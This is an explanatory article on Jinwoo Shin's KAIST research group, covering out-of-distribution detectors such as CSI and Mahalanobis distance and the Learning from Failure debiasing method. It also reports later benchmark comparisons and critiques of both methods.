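# Jinwoo Shin's research at KAIST on out-of-distribution detection, debiasing and robustness

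## The research group and the failures it studies

Jinwoo Shin is a machine-learning researcher at KAIST, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology. His group studies, among other things, why neural networks fail on data unlike the data they learned from, and how to detect or prevent such failures. Its two best-known methods in this area appeared in 2020 at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. CSI flags images of an unfamiliar kind, and Learning from Failure trains a classifier to rely less on a misleading cue. Since then the group has moved towards image generators, language models and robots, where it still studies some of the same problems.

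### The laboratory

Shin earned his doctorate in mathematics at MIT in 2010, with a thesis on how devices can share a communication channel without central control. He held research posts at Georgia Tech and IBM before joining KAIST in 2013. His early papers are mostly in applied probability and theoretical computer science. According to KAIST's profile page *Jinwoo Shin*, he turned to the algorithmic foundations of machine learning after joining KAIST. He belongs to both the Kim Jaechul Graduate School of AI and the School of Electrical Engineering. He has held a KAIST endowed chair since 2020 and an ICT (information and communications technology) endowed chair since 2025. In May 2026, Robotics and Automation News (2026) identified him as chief scientist of RLWRLD, which develops AI models for robots.

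Shin's laboratory wrote most of its papers on reliability while it was called the Algorithmic Intelligence Laboratory, or ALIN Lab, the name still used on KAIST's faculty page *Shin, Jinwoo*. By November 2026 it had become the Algorithmic General Intelligence Laboratory (AGI-LAB), which KAIST places in the Graduate School of AI on the university's Yangjae campus. An early list of the school's core faculty, *Facts and Figures*, puts Shin first, and the school had 13 professors at the time. The school took its present name after Kim Jae-cheol, honorary chairman of the Dongwon Group, pledged 50 billion won over ten years, as Hwang reported in *Chairman Kim Jae-cheol's 'AI Voyage'.. 50 Billion Won Donation to KAIST*.

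The group spans the two departments. On the CSI paper, Jihoon Tack listed the Graduate School of AI as his affiliation, Sangwoo Mo and Jongheon Jeong listed Electrical Engineering, and Shin listed both.

### Three ways for a classifier to fail

A neural network classifier might sort photos into boats, cars and planes. Its designer shows it thousands of labelled photos and adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. For each new photo, the network computes one score per class, and a standard last step, the softmax, turns those scores into percentages that sum to 100. The highest percentage serves as the network's confidence.

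If a network trained to classify photos as boat, car or plane is given a photo of a dog, its percentages still have to sum to 100 over those three classes. There is no entry for "none of these", and the training did not teach the network to spread the percentages evenly, so it may well label the dog a boat with 95% confidence. New photos drawn from the same source as the training data are *in-distribution*. The dog photo is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) because it comes from a different source, in this case a type of object that was not in the training data.

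The usual remedy is a detector, an extra score that should be high for in-distribution photos and low for the dog, so that the system can decline to answer or pass the photo to a person. Detectors are hard to build because the designer has only the training data, while OOD inputs can differ from it in any way, as Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) explain at the start of *CSI*. The designer can collect some dogs, chairs and X-rays to train on, but the detector may then detect little else.

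*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of a training set in which boats are the only objects photographed on water. A network can then identify boats from the water alone and never learn what a boat looks like. The link between water and boats is a *spurious correlation*, a relationship between a cue and the right answer that holds in the training data but not in general.

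The problem is easy to miss. Suppose a training set contains only boats and cars, with 1,000 photos of each. Of the boats, 990 are afloat and 10 sit on trailers. Of the cars, 990 are on roads and 10 are parked against a lake. The rule "water means boat, no water means car" is right on 1,980 of the 2,000 photos, or 99%. The 1,980 photos that this misleading cue classifies correctly are called *bias-aligned* samples, and the 20 it classifies wrongly are called *bias-conflicting*. A network that follows the rule will also score about 99% on new photos from the same source, so testing on them won't reveal the problem. On a test set where half the boats and half the cars have water behind them, it will score 50%, the same as random guessing.

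Nam and colleagues state the condition formally. A dataset is biased if it has some attribute $a_b$ besides the right answer $y$ such that

$$H(y \mid a_b) \approx 0,$$

and if a classifier could learn to read that attribute off the input. Here $H$ is conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the answer once the cue is known. In the boat example it is about 0.08 bits, against 1 bit for someone who has not seen the background. The definition is silent on whether a network will in fact pick up the cue, and that turns out to matter a good deal for their method.

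As a real-world example of the failure, Nam and colleagues cite face-recognition software in digital cameras that was trained on Caucasian faces and too often classified Asian people as blinking.

The remaining failure is misclassifying photos whose right answer has not changed. Fog or a shaking camera can make the network label a boat as a plane, even though it would have recognised the same boat on a clear day. The general term for a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on is *distribution shift*. It covers fog, a dog among the boats, and a change in how often boats appear on land. An engineer wants different responses to these shifts. The network should decline to classify the dog, but it should still recognise the boat in fog. Refusing every foggy photo would be safe but not very useful.

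An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change that someone makes to an input, such as a photo, to cause a model to make a mistake. The change to each pixel may be too faint for a person to notice. Because an attacker searches for the network's weak points, a network that copes with fog on average may still be easy to fool on purpose.

### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each photo a score, and someone has to choose the threshold below which the system rejects a photo. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers commonly use *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here the familiar photos are the positive cases, so AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random familiar photo higher than a random unfamiliar one.

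Suppose three familiar photos score 9, 7 and 4, and two unfamiliar ones score 5 and 2. There are six ways to pair a familiar photo with an unfamiliar one, and a pair is in the right order when the familiar photo scores higher. The photos scoring 9 and 7 score higher than both unfamiliar ones, which gives four correct pairs. The photo scoring 4 is above the 2 but below the 5, which gives one more. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 83%.

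A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and random scores give 50% on average. A value below 50% means that the detector tends to rate unfamiliar images as more familiar than the familiar ones. Tack and colleagues quote an earlier result for PixelCNN++, a network that estimates how probable an image is. After training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos of animals and vehicles, it reached an AUROC of 8.3% when the unfamiliar images were house numbers. In more than nine out of ten pairs, it rated the house number as more probable than a photo of the kind it had trained on.

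AUROC is calculated without choosing a cut-off, so it doesn't show which errors a given cut-off would produce. In the example with five photos, rejecting everything that scores below 6 catches both unfamiliar photos but also rejects one familiar one. Rejecting everything below 3 keeps all the familiar photos but misses one unfamiliar one. The detector's AUROC is 83% in both cases. AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare unfamiliar inputs are, although in use that rarity largely determines what share of the alarms are false.

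### The publication record

ML Anthology's page *Shin, Jinwoo* listed 177 publications in July 2026. By a rough count of titles, about 40 of them, a little under a quarter, concern robustness, unfamiliar inputs, bias or misuse. The count could shift by several either way, because some papers appear twice, once as a workshop version, and papers on learning from wrongly labelled data may or may not belong in the group. Most of the rest are about robot control, video generation, the design of molecules, or smaller and faster networks. Of the four papers listed for the 2026 ICLR conference, two concern models that control robots, one concerns faster image generation, and one, *RedacBench*, tests whether AI can remove secrets from text.

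Shin is usually listed last or near last on these papers, and the first authors are mostly doctoral students. Kimin Lee, who defended his thesis in 2019 according to KAIST's *News*, led a 2018 paper that proposed a single framework for detecting OOD inputs and adversarial attacks. Tack and Mo contributed equally to CSI. Junhyun Nam, who finished his doctorate in 2022, led Learning from Failure and two later papers on spurious correlations, one of them about image generators.

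Jongheon Jeong, who finished in 2023, was first author of most of the group's work on *certified robustness*. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation below a stated size can change the network's answer on a given input. Jeong and Shin's papers from 2020 onwards concern smoothed classifiers, which add random noise to a photo many times, classify each noisy copy and return the most common answer. The larger the majority for that answer, the larger the perturbation the guarantee covers. This method requires running the network many times for each photo, and its guarantee covers only small perturbations, not photos of things the network wasn't trained to recognise.

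Two later papers extend the subject to generated content. June Suk Choi led *DiffusionGuard*, which protects photos from malicious editing by *diffusion models*, generators that make images by removing noise step by step. Kimin Lee returned as its last author. Hyunseok Lee and Tack led *ReMoDetect*, which uses a *reward model* to recognise text written by language models. A reward model is trained on human preferences to score another model's outputs.

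The laboratory's own list, KAIST's *Publications*, had reached 209 numbered conference papers and 37 journal papers by January 2026. Some of them do not have Shin as an author, so a paper's presence on the list is not enough to credit Shin with it. Several of these would interest a reader concerned with safety: a prompting method meant to make language-model agents safer, a data-poisoning attack on image generators, and *WinCLIP*, an anomaly detector whose first authors include Jeong. Independent indexes can also mix in papers by other people with the same name. The *Jinwoo Shin* entry in the dblp bibliography includes a 2023 paper on helping wheelchair users into lifts, which looks like the work of a namesake.

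### What the group says it is for

On its KAIST home page, the laboratory describes its general mission as understanding and developing intelligent algorithms that arise in scientific computing. It does not mention reliability there or present itself as a safety laboratory. The case for reliability appears in individual papers and differs between them.

In their closing remarks on social impact, Tack and colleagues call novelty detection "an essential ingredient for building safe and reliable intelligent systems", citing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues that includes robustness to distribution shift among its five problems. Their own examples are medical diagnosis, self-driving cars, fraud detection and factory inspection. Nam and colleagues do not cite the agenda. They are concerned about discrimination and warn that people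 often deploy biased models without noticing the bias. A Korean government grant for detecting and reducing bias in AI models and training data helped to fund the work. The papers therefore have a real but limited connection to AI safety as a field, and a reader could understand both methods without it.

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, lists Shin among the AI scientists who signed its 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisation confirmed signatories by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, so the signature is good evidence that he endorsed the statement, though weak evidence about why his students built an image detector three years earlier. Shin and Kimin Lee also co-wrote *A Definition of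 AGI*, a 33-author paper from October 2025 led by the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks.

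## Detecting unfamiliar inputs with CSI

Two years before CSI, the group published a detector that works with any classifier whose training is already finished. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, set aside the classifier's percentages and looked one step earlier, at its *features*. These are the numbers, often several hundred per photo, that the network computes just before the class scores. Photos of boats tend to have similar features, and so do photos of cars. The detector stores the average features of each class and measures how far a new photo lies from the nearest average:

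$$M(x) = \max_c \; -(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the photo's features, $\mu_c$ is the average of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance, which describes how training photos scatter around their class averages. The formula is the squared *Mahalanobis distance* with a minus sign, so that familiar photos score higher. A deviation counts more in directions where the training photos vary little. A photo of a dog may be far from every average even when the softmax labels it a boat with 95% confidence.

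The argument for this distance assumes that the classes form Gaussian clouds of the same shape. If they do, class probabilities take exactly the softmax form. But a softmax network's features need not be Gaussian, and Lee and colleagues wrote only that they "might" be. To check, they classified photos by the nearest class average and roughly matched the softmax's accuracy. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) counts this result as support for the assumption.

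In one test, the network was trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 classes, and the OOD images came from LSUN, a collection of scenes. With the threshold set to keep 95% of familiar photos, the detector caught 90.9% of the LSUN images, compared with 45.6% for ODIN, the best earlier method. But the detector combined scores from several layers of the network, and the researchers had fitted the weight of each score on examples that included LSUN images. When they used adversarial images for the fitting instead, the detector caught only 56.6%, though this was still more than ODIN's 31.6% under the same restriction.

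The method also needs class labels, both to train the classifier and to compute the averages. A factory may have thousands of photos of parts without defects but no classes to sort them into. Tack and colleagues designed CSI, short for "contrasting shifted instances", to learn from unlabelled photos, even when they all show one kind of object.

### Learning by contrast

CSI builds on *contrastive learning*, which trains a network by comparing photos with one another. The version it uses, SimCLR, makes two altered copies of every photo in a batch by cropping, flipping and recolouring it at random. The network turns each copy into a vector, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow. Training pushes the arrows for two copies of the same photo to point the same way, and the arrows for different photos to point in different directions. The other copy of the same photo is the *positive*,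 and copies of all other photos are *negatives*. For a copy $x$ with positive $x_+$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z(x), z(x_+))/\tau)}{\sum_{x'} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z(x), z(x'))/\tau)}$$

where $z$ is the vector and the sum runs over the positive and all the negatives. The similarity, $\mathrm{sim}$, is the cosine of the angle between two vectors: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles. The constant $\tau$, which Tack and colleagues set to 0.5, controls how much the most similar negatives dominate the sum. The loss falls as the positive's share of the sum grows.

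SimCLR's inventors had found that rotation was a poor alteration because it can make the network worse at telling classes apart. Tack and colleagues kept rotation but used it to create negatives instead of positives. Each photo enters the batch at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and CSI treats the four orientations as different photos. A batch of 512 images holds 128 photos, and two copies of each image make 1,024 copies. Each copy has one positive and 1,022 negatives, six of which show the same photo at another angle. A boat on its side is meant to stand in for the OOD examples that the designer doesn't have. It shares the colours and textures of the upright boat, so the network has to learn something about how a boat's parts are arranged to separate the two.

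CSI adds a second task, in which a small classifier on top of the network predicts which of the four rotations was applied to the image. Training minimises the sum of the two losses.

### From vectors to a score

To score a new photo, CSI finds the training photo whose vector is most similar and multiplies that similarity by the length of the new photo's own vector:

$$s(x) = \max_m \mathrm{sim}(z(x_m), z(x)) \cdot \lVert z(x) \rVert$$

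The vectors' length is a surprisingly helpful signal, because the loss depends only on their direction. But Tack and colleagues saw familiar photos acquire longer vectors than unfamiliar ones as training went on. They guess that lengthening the vectors is an easy way for the network to bring two copies of a photo closer in angle.

CSI repeats the calculation at all four rotations, each time comparing the rotated photo with training photos rotated by the same amount. It divides each result by the average vector length of the training photos at that rotation, so that no rotation dominates, and adds the four results. The table shows this calculation for a network trained on boats. All the numbers are invented, including the average vector length, which is 10 at every rotation.

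| Rotation | Boat: similarity × length ÷ 10 | Dog: similarity × length ÷ 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.95 × 12 ÷ 10 = 1.14 | 0.60 × 7 ÷ 10 = 0.42 |
| 90° | 0.90 × 11 ÷ 10 = 0.99 | 0.50 × 6 ÷ 10 = 0.30 |
| 180° | 0.90 × 10 ÷ 10 = 0.90 | 0.50 × 6 ÷ 10 = 0.30 |
| 270° | 0.92 × 10 ÷ 10 = 0.92 | 0.55 × 6 ÷ 10 = 0.33 |
| Sum | 3.95 | 1.35 |

The other half of the score measures how strongly the rotation-guessing classifier favours the correct rotation each time, again relative to the training average. If that adds 3.9 for the boat and 2.1 for the dog, the totals are 7.85 and 3.45. An average training photo would score 8, four from each half, so a threshold of 6 would accept the boat and reject the dog.

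### The results in 2020

For their main test, Tack and colleagues trained CSI on a single class of CIFAR-10, treated the other nine as unfamiliar, and repeated this for every class. The average AUROC was 94.3%, compared with 90.1% for the best earlier method. On ImageNet-30, a set of larger photos in 30 classes, CSI averaged 91.6%, compared with an earlier best of 85.7%. It did much worse on some pairs of classes. A network trained only on cats separated them from dogs with an AUROC of 67%, and one trained on deer scored 69% against horses.

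The ablation, in which the researchers removed or changed one component at a time, is good evidence that it matters how CSI treats rotated images. Plain SimCLR scored 87.9% on the same test. Treating rotated images as positives lowered this to 76.5%, while the full CSI method, which treats them as negatives and adds the rotation-guessing task, scored 94.3%. Rotated negatives alone gave 91.6% and guessing alone gave 88.6%, so each part contributes. A simple classifier trained on CSI's features sorted CIFAR-10 photos with 90.2% accuracy, against 90.5% for plain SimCLR, so CSI did not produce better features in general.

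A variant of CSI for labeled data treats photos as positives when they share both a class and a rotation, then trains an ordinary classifier on the resulting features. The researchers also measured *calibration*, meaning whether predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Their measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. On CIFAR-10, this error was 6.44% with standard training and 4.40% with CSI, while accuracy rose from 93.0% to 94.8%. Averaging predictions over the four rotations reduced the error further to 3.50%, but made prediction four times slower. Contrastive training with labels but without CSI's additions gave an error of 5.56%, so those additions account for only part of the improvement.

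Tack and colleagues also found that a faulty resizing step had left visible noise in two of the field's most popular test sets, which contain LSUN and ImageNet images shrunk to the size of CIFAR photos. To show how much this mattered, they wrote a score that uses no neural network. It adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and compares the total with the average for training photos. This score reached an AUROC of 95.7% on the LSUN set and 90.5% on the ImageNet set, but fell to 44.1% and 52.8%, roughly chance, on versions that the researchers resized properly. CSI's AUROC on LSUN also fell, from 97.5% to 90.3%.

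The faulty datasets came from the researchers behind ODIN, the method compared with the Mahalanobis detector in 2018. The Mahalanobis detector's near-perfect results on datasets with the same names are therefore probably due partly to the noise.

### Choosing a rotation and paying for it

Rotation works as a negative only if a rotated photo looks wrong. Fabric, steel surfaces and aerial photos have no right way up. Tack and colleagues tested CSI on texture photos, with images of textiles as the unfamiliar inputs, and found that it detected them less well with rotation than plain SimCLR did. Detection improved over SimCLR when they used Gaussian noise, which adds random speckle, instead of rotation.

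Someone therefore has to choose the transformation, and the researchers suggest a way to do it without OOD data. They train plain SimCLR, measure how easily it distinguishes transformed photos from originals, and pick the transformation it distinguishes most easily. On CIFAR-10 this picks rotation, which also performed best of the six they tried. The rule is less reliable further down the ranking. Cutting out a patch of the image ranked third on this measure but only fifth in performance. The rule also doesn't measure whether a transformation resembles the unfamiliar inputs the model will actually receive.

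CSI's main results also depend on extra computation for every test photo, because it averages its score over random crops and colour changes as well as rotations. With 40 random samples per photo it scored 94.3% on CIFAR-10; with 4 it scored 92.2%, which halves its lead over the earlier record. *Class-Specific Semantic Reconstruction for Open Set Recognition* (2022) leaves CSI's test-time augmentation out of its comparison for fairness. CSI also compares each new photo with stored vectors for every training photo, but replacing those vectors with a representative set 1% the size lowered its CIFAR-10 score by only about 0.1 points.

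### Later comparisons

Researchers outside KAIST have since tested both detectors under common conditions. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, compared about 40 methods on the same datasets, and dropped the faulty LSUN and ImageNet sets on the strength of the CSI paper. They divided the unfamiliar images into *near-OOD*, which resemble the training photos, and *far-OOD*, such as digits and textures. These are their results for networks trained on CIFAR-10 with labels:

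| Method | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 88.0% | 90.7% | 95.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2% | 89.7% | 95.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6% | 93.0% | 95.1% |
| CSI | 89.5% | 92.0% | 91.2% |

CSI beats the softmax by about a point but loses nearly four points of accuracy. The nearest-neighbour method, which compares a photo's features with those of training photos and needs no special training, does better than CSI on all three measures. So does RotPred, an older method that trains a classifier to recognise rotations alongside its main task. RotPred reached 92.7% on near-OOD images, so the contrastive part of CSI gave no visible advantage here.

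CSI did worse on CIFAR-100, where its far-OOD AUROC was 66.3%, against 77.8% for softmax confidence, and its classification accuracy was 61.6%, against 77.3%. Zhang and colleagues could not run CSI on the full ImageNet with the computers they had.

These results may understate CSI's performance. The network's accuracy of 91.2% is well below the 94.8% that Tack and colleagues reported, so it may not have been trained adequately. The benchmark also tests classifiers trained with labels, while CSI's strongest results were for single classes without labels. Still, CSI offers little beyond what a simpler method provides to anyone who already has a classifier trained with labels.

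The Mahalanobis detector's performance dropped more. Its multi-layer version, which produced the best results of 2018, scored only 60.4% on near-OOD images. Zhang and colleagues tuned each method on OOD images from classes that were not in the test, and they criticise the 2018 paper, among others, for tuning on test samples. This difference in tuning may explain part of the drop.

### Do the detectors answer the right question?

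In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that training a classifier only on familiar classes does not require it to learn the features that would reveal an unfamiliar one. They trained a network on planes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, and its features for the two animals largely overlapped. The Mahalanobis detector scored 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

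Even when a network's features contain the useful information, the detector can't identify which feature directions to use. Li and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet and kept only the directions that best separated a given OOD set, which raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one OOD set made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing in advance what the unfamiliar inputs will be.

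One of their experiments undercuts the reasoning of 2018, because it suggests that a model can describe the familiar data well without being a good detector. They replaced the measured covariance, step by step, with one that treats all directions alike, which turns the Mahalanobis distance into ordinary distance. With each step, the Gaussian model fitted the familiar photos less well, but detection improved. Lee and colleagues had found the opposite on CIFAR-10, where Mahalanobis distance worked better than ordinary distance.

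Li and colleagues list CSI among the feature-based methods, though their main target is supervised classifiers. Their first objection applies only partly to CSI, because contrastive learning trains the network to distinguish every photo from every other, whatever their classes. The second still applies, because CSI relies on similarity and vector length to detect any unfamiliar input, and its score of 67% on cats against dogs suggests that these sometimes fail.

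Other critics have looked at the tests themselves:

- *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) compares detectors across 17 domains and finds that their rankings do not carry over from one to another. Mahalanobis distance has the best average but fails badly on ImageNet. One supposedly far-OOD image turned out to be a copy of an ImageNet validation image.
- *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes an error that makes detectors look too weak. If the "unfamiliar" class was in the training data after all, a detector that correctly treats it as familiar loses points. In one case the AUROC was 32.6%, and it rose to 91.1% once the researchers really left the class out.

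Most benchmarks also concentrate on new classes, although a deployed system may encounter fog or a different camera more often. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted and restyled photos of known classes to the images that detectors should accept in their ImageNet test, the near-OOD AUROC of most detectors fell by more than 10 points, because the detectors were rejecting these photos along with those of new classes.

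The kind of shift may also explain a disagreement about generative models, which model the data itself. Li and colleagues conclude that these are not a principled solution either, because how probable an input is under the training data differs from how likely it is to have come from somewhere else. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports that only generative methods protected against model failure on recordings of brain activity. That study made its OOD data by altering real recordings, whereas the image benchmarks mostly test for new classes, so a method that does best on one kind of test may be unsuited to the other.

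### Detectors built on pretrained models

CSI learns its features from scratch, often from a few thousand photos, whereas many later detectors start from a network already trained on a vast collection of images. Zhang and colleagues found that DINOv2, a large network trained without labels, outperformed a standard ImageNet classifier on every OOD test they ran. Li and colleagues agree that scale helps, but found that the largest DINOv2 model still had over 5% error on a hard near-OOD test. They call this error irreducible, but they measured it with a linear classifier trained on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images, so a more flexible method might do somewhat better. Pretraining can also make tests unfair. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images, warns that pretrained models may already have seen images similar to the test set, which would inflate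 their scores.

Shin's group has also moved in this direction. *CLIP Meets Diffusion* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2025) presents CLIPFusion, which detects defects in manufactured objects without any training of its own. It combines CLIP, a network that matches images with text, and the diffusion model Stable Diffusion. CLIP compares each patch of a photo with descriptions of normal and damaged objects. The diffusion model receives the photo together with a word such as "crack" or "hole", and CLIPFusion uses the parts of the image that the model associates most strongly with that word. If a photo of an undamaged object is available, CLIPFusion also compares the two photos' features location by location.

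The two models have different strengths. On MVTec-AD, a standard industrial test set, with one reference photo per type of object, CLIP alone reached an AUROC of 93.5% at deciding whether an object was defective, compared with 87.2% for the diffusion model. The diffusion model was slightly better at marking the defective pixels, with 95.1% to CLIP's 94.7%. Combining the two raised the scores to 95.4% for detecting defective objects and 95.8% for marking the pixels. The combination took about 1.2 seconds per photo, compared with 9.5 seconds for WinCLIP, the earlier CLIP-based detector.

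CLIPFusion removes the need to choose a rotation or any other transformation, but someone still has to supply the words for likely defects. It also performs worse on VisA, the other test set. It scored 79.5% there at detecting defective objects from text descriptions alone, and adding a single photo of a defect-free object raised the score to 86.5%.

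## Learning from Failure and robustness to distribution shift

CSI and similar detectors help a system decide whether to answer at all. They are little use when a classifier trained to recognize boats labels one on a trailer "car" because there is no water behind it. Learning from Failure (LfF) tries to fix the classifier itself. During training, it looks for the few photos that contradict the misleading cue and gives them more weight, without the designer having to identify those photos or label the cue.

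### When a cue does harm

Nam and colleagues started with Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits that they coloured themselves. They paired each digit with a colour and gave that colour to 99% of the digit's images. The other 1% had one of the nine other colours. A network trained on these images identified 50.34% of the digits correctly on a test set where colour and digit were unrelated. When trained instead on images without the pairing, it scored 96.41%.

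They then swapped the roles, so that the network had to name the colour and the digit became the misleading cue. This time the pairing barely reduced accuracy, from 100% to 99.97%. They found the same asymmetry in Corrupted CIFAR-10, which pairs each type of object with a type of image damage, such as fog or frost. The pairing reduced accuracy at recognising objects from 80.00% to 22.72%, but accuracy at recognising the damage only from 99.62% to 98.34%.

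Nam and colleagues conclude that a cue does harm only if it is easier to learn than the right answer. They didn't measure ease of learning separately, so this is partly an interpretation of the results. In a further test, milder image damage misled the network less. But milder damage also makes the objects easier to see, so the test doesn't isolate the difficulty of the cue.

Learning from Failure also tracked the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, separately for bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images. When the cue was harmful, the loss on aligned images soon fell to almost zero, while the loss on conflicting images rose at first and started to fall only later. When the cue was harmless, the two curves were nearly the same. A high loss early in training is therefore a sign that an image may contradict a harmful cue.

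### Two networks trained together

LfF trains two networks on the same batches of images, and the first is meant to become as biased as possible. Ordinary training minimises cross entropy, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. The biased network minimises *generalized cross entropy* instead:

$$\mathrm{GCE} = \frac{1-p^q}{q}$$

Nam and colleagues set $q$ to 0.7, the value used in the paper that introduced this loss. As $q$ approaches 0, the formula turns into ordinary cross entropy. The gradient, which determines how an example changes the network, is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p^q$. An example with $p = 0.99$ keeps more than 99% of its usual influence, while one with $p = 0.02$ keeps only about 6%. If a network learns the cue first, the conflicting examples therefore do little to make it learn anything else.

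The second network, which is meant to be free of the bias, uses ordinary cross entropy but multiplies each example's loss by a weight:

$$W = \frac{\mathrm{CE}_B}{\mathrm{CE}_B + \mathrm{CE}_D}$$

Here $\mathrm{CE}_B$ and $\mathrm{CE}_D$ are the cross-entropy losses of the biased and debiased networks on that example. Suppose the photo shows a boat on water, and the biased network gives "boat" a probability of 0.99 while the debiased network gives it 0.7. The losses are 0.010 and 0.357, so $W$ is about 0.03. For a boat on a trailer, the probabilities might be 0.02 and 0.3. The losses are then 3.91 and 1.20, and $W$ is about 0.76.

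If each of the 2,000 boat and car photos in the earlier example had the weight just calculated for its kind, the 20 conflicting photos would have about 22% of the total weight instead of 1%. The weighting rule has no adjustable settings of its own, though Nam and colleagues average each example's losses over time to keep training stable.

### The results in 2020

In the hardest tests, 99.5% of the training images were bias-aligned, which leaves about 300 conflicting images out of 60,000 in Colored MNIST. On test sets without the pairing, LfF raised accuracy from 35.34% to 63.39% for Colored MNIST and from 17.93% to 31.66% for Corrupted CIFAR-10. Both gains are large, but the network trained on Corrupted CIFAR-10 still misclassified more than two thirds of the test images.

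Generalized cross entropy was essential to LfF. On Colored MNIST with 99% aligned images, LfF scored 74.01%. When the researchers trained the biased network with ordinary cross entropy instead, the debiased network scored 49.90%, slightly below the 50.34% of ordinary training. This is probably because a network trained with ordinary cross entropy also learns some of the digits, so its loss on conflicting images falls and those images lose their extra weight.

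The researchers also tried LfF on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photos of celebrities' faces. The task was to tell whether a person had blond hair, and the misleading cue was gender, because few of the blond people in the photos are men. They compared LfF with Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), which sorts the training images into groups by answer and cue and concentrates on the group with the highest loss. Group DRO needs a gender label for every training image, while LfF doesn't use these labels in training. On images that contradict the cue, ordinary training scored 52.52%, LfF 81.24% and Group DRO 83.40%.

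For a more realistic test, Nam and colleagues built Biased Action Recognition (BAR), a dataset of photos showing six actions, each with a typical setting, such as climbing on a rock wall or diving underwater. Paid workers answered questions about what each photo showed. The training set had 1,941 photos of the actions in their typical settings, and the test set had 654 photos of the same actions elsewhere. Average accuracy rose from 51.85% with ordinary training to 62.98% with LfF. ReBias, an earlier method that also works without cue labels, scored 59.74%. LfF's gain over ordinary training varied by action, with accuracy rising by 20 points on climbing but only from 28.62% to 33.72% on throwing.

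### What has to be true for it to work

LfF depends on the cue being easier to learn than the answer. If it isn't, the examples that are hard for the biased network may have nothing to do with the cue. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that the designer has to judge whether the bias meets this condition. They regard this as a yes-or-no question that takes little effort to answer, but it is hard to answer about a cue that nobody has noticed.

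They also assume that the training data contains some conflicting examples. BAR doesn't fit this assumption well, because the workers' answers were meant to keep all the atypical photos out of the training set. LfF may have helped because a few remained, or because it gave more weight to photos where the typical place was less obvious. The researchers attribute the gain to training on "relatively hard" photos, which is compatible with either explanation.

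A more serious problem is that an example can be hard because its label is wrong. If someone mistakenly labels a boat on water "car", the biased network will confidently answer "boat" and have a high loss. LfF can't distinguish this photo from one of a real car parked by a lake, so it gives both a large weight. In the boat example, 20 such mistakes would match the number of genuine conflicting photos. Generalized cross entropy was invented for training on wrongly labelled data, where it helps a network ignore examples that don't fit the pattern, but LfF gives those examples extra weight when it trains the second network.

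Nam and colleagues point out the similarity to research on wrong labels, but none of their experiments varies the number of labelling mistakes. Standard datasets do contain such mistakes. In *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023) looked at ImageNet photos that a classifier seemed to get wrong and found bees labelled "fly" and wild boars labelled "pig".

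### Comparisons and the problem of tuning

Later studies usually divide the test examples into groups by answer and cue, such as blond men or waterbirds on land, and report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy for the group where the classifier does worst. The table below uses figures collected in *Spread Spurious Attribute* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022), a later paper from Shin's group. Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the cue is the presence of negating words. In CivilComments, the task is to decide whether an online comment is toxic, and the cue is the mention of groups such as Muslims or women.

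| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 89.2% | 88.5% | 76.6% | 69.1% |

LfF beats ordinary training on all four datasets, but by a wide margin only on CelebA, where it also lowered average accuracy from 95.6% to 85.1%. The figures in the first three rows come from *Just Train Twice* (2021), which is independent of KAIST but not a neutral source, because it proposed a competing method. That method trains an ordinary network briefly, then trains a second one with extra weight on the examples that the first got wrong. Its results suggest that stopping the first network's training early can have much the same effect as using generalized cross entropy.

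All the methods in the table used cue labels on a separate validation set to choose settings such as the learning rate. This matters for the claim that LfF works without such labels, because when *Just Train Twice* chose the settings by average accuracy instead, the worst-group accuracy of both LfF and its own method fell sharply on Waterbirds and CelebA. Nam, Kim and colleagues agree that the labelled validation examples are critical to LfF's worst-group performance. The original LfF experiments took $q$ from earlier work and trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, but those settings may not work on a new dataset.

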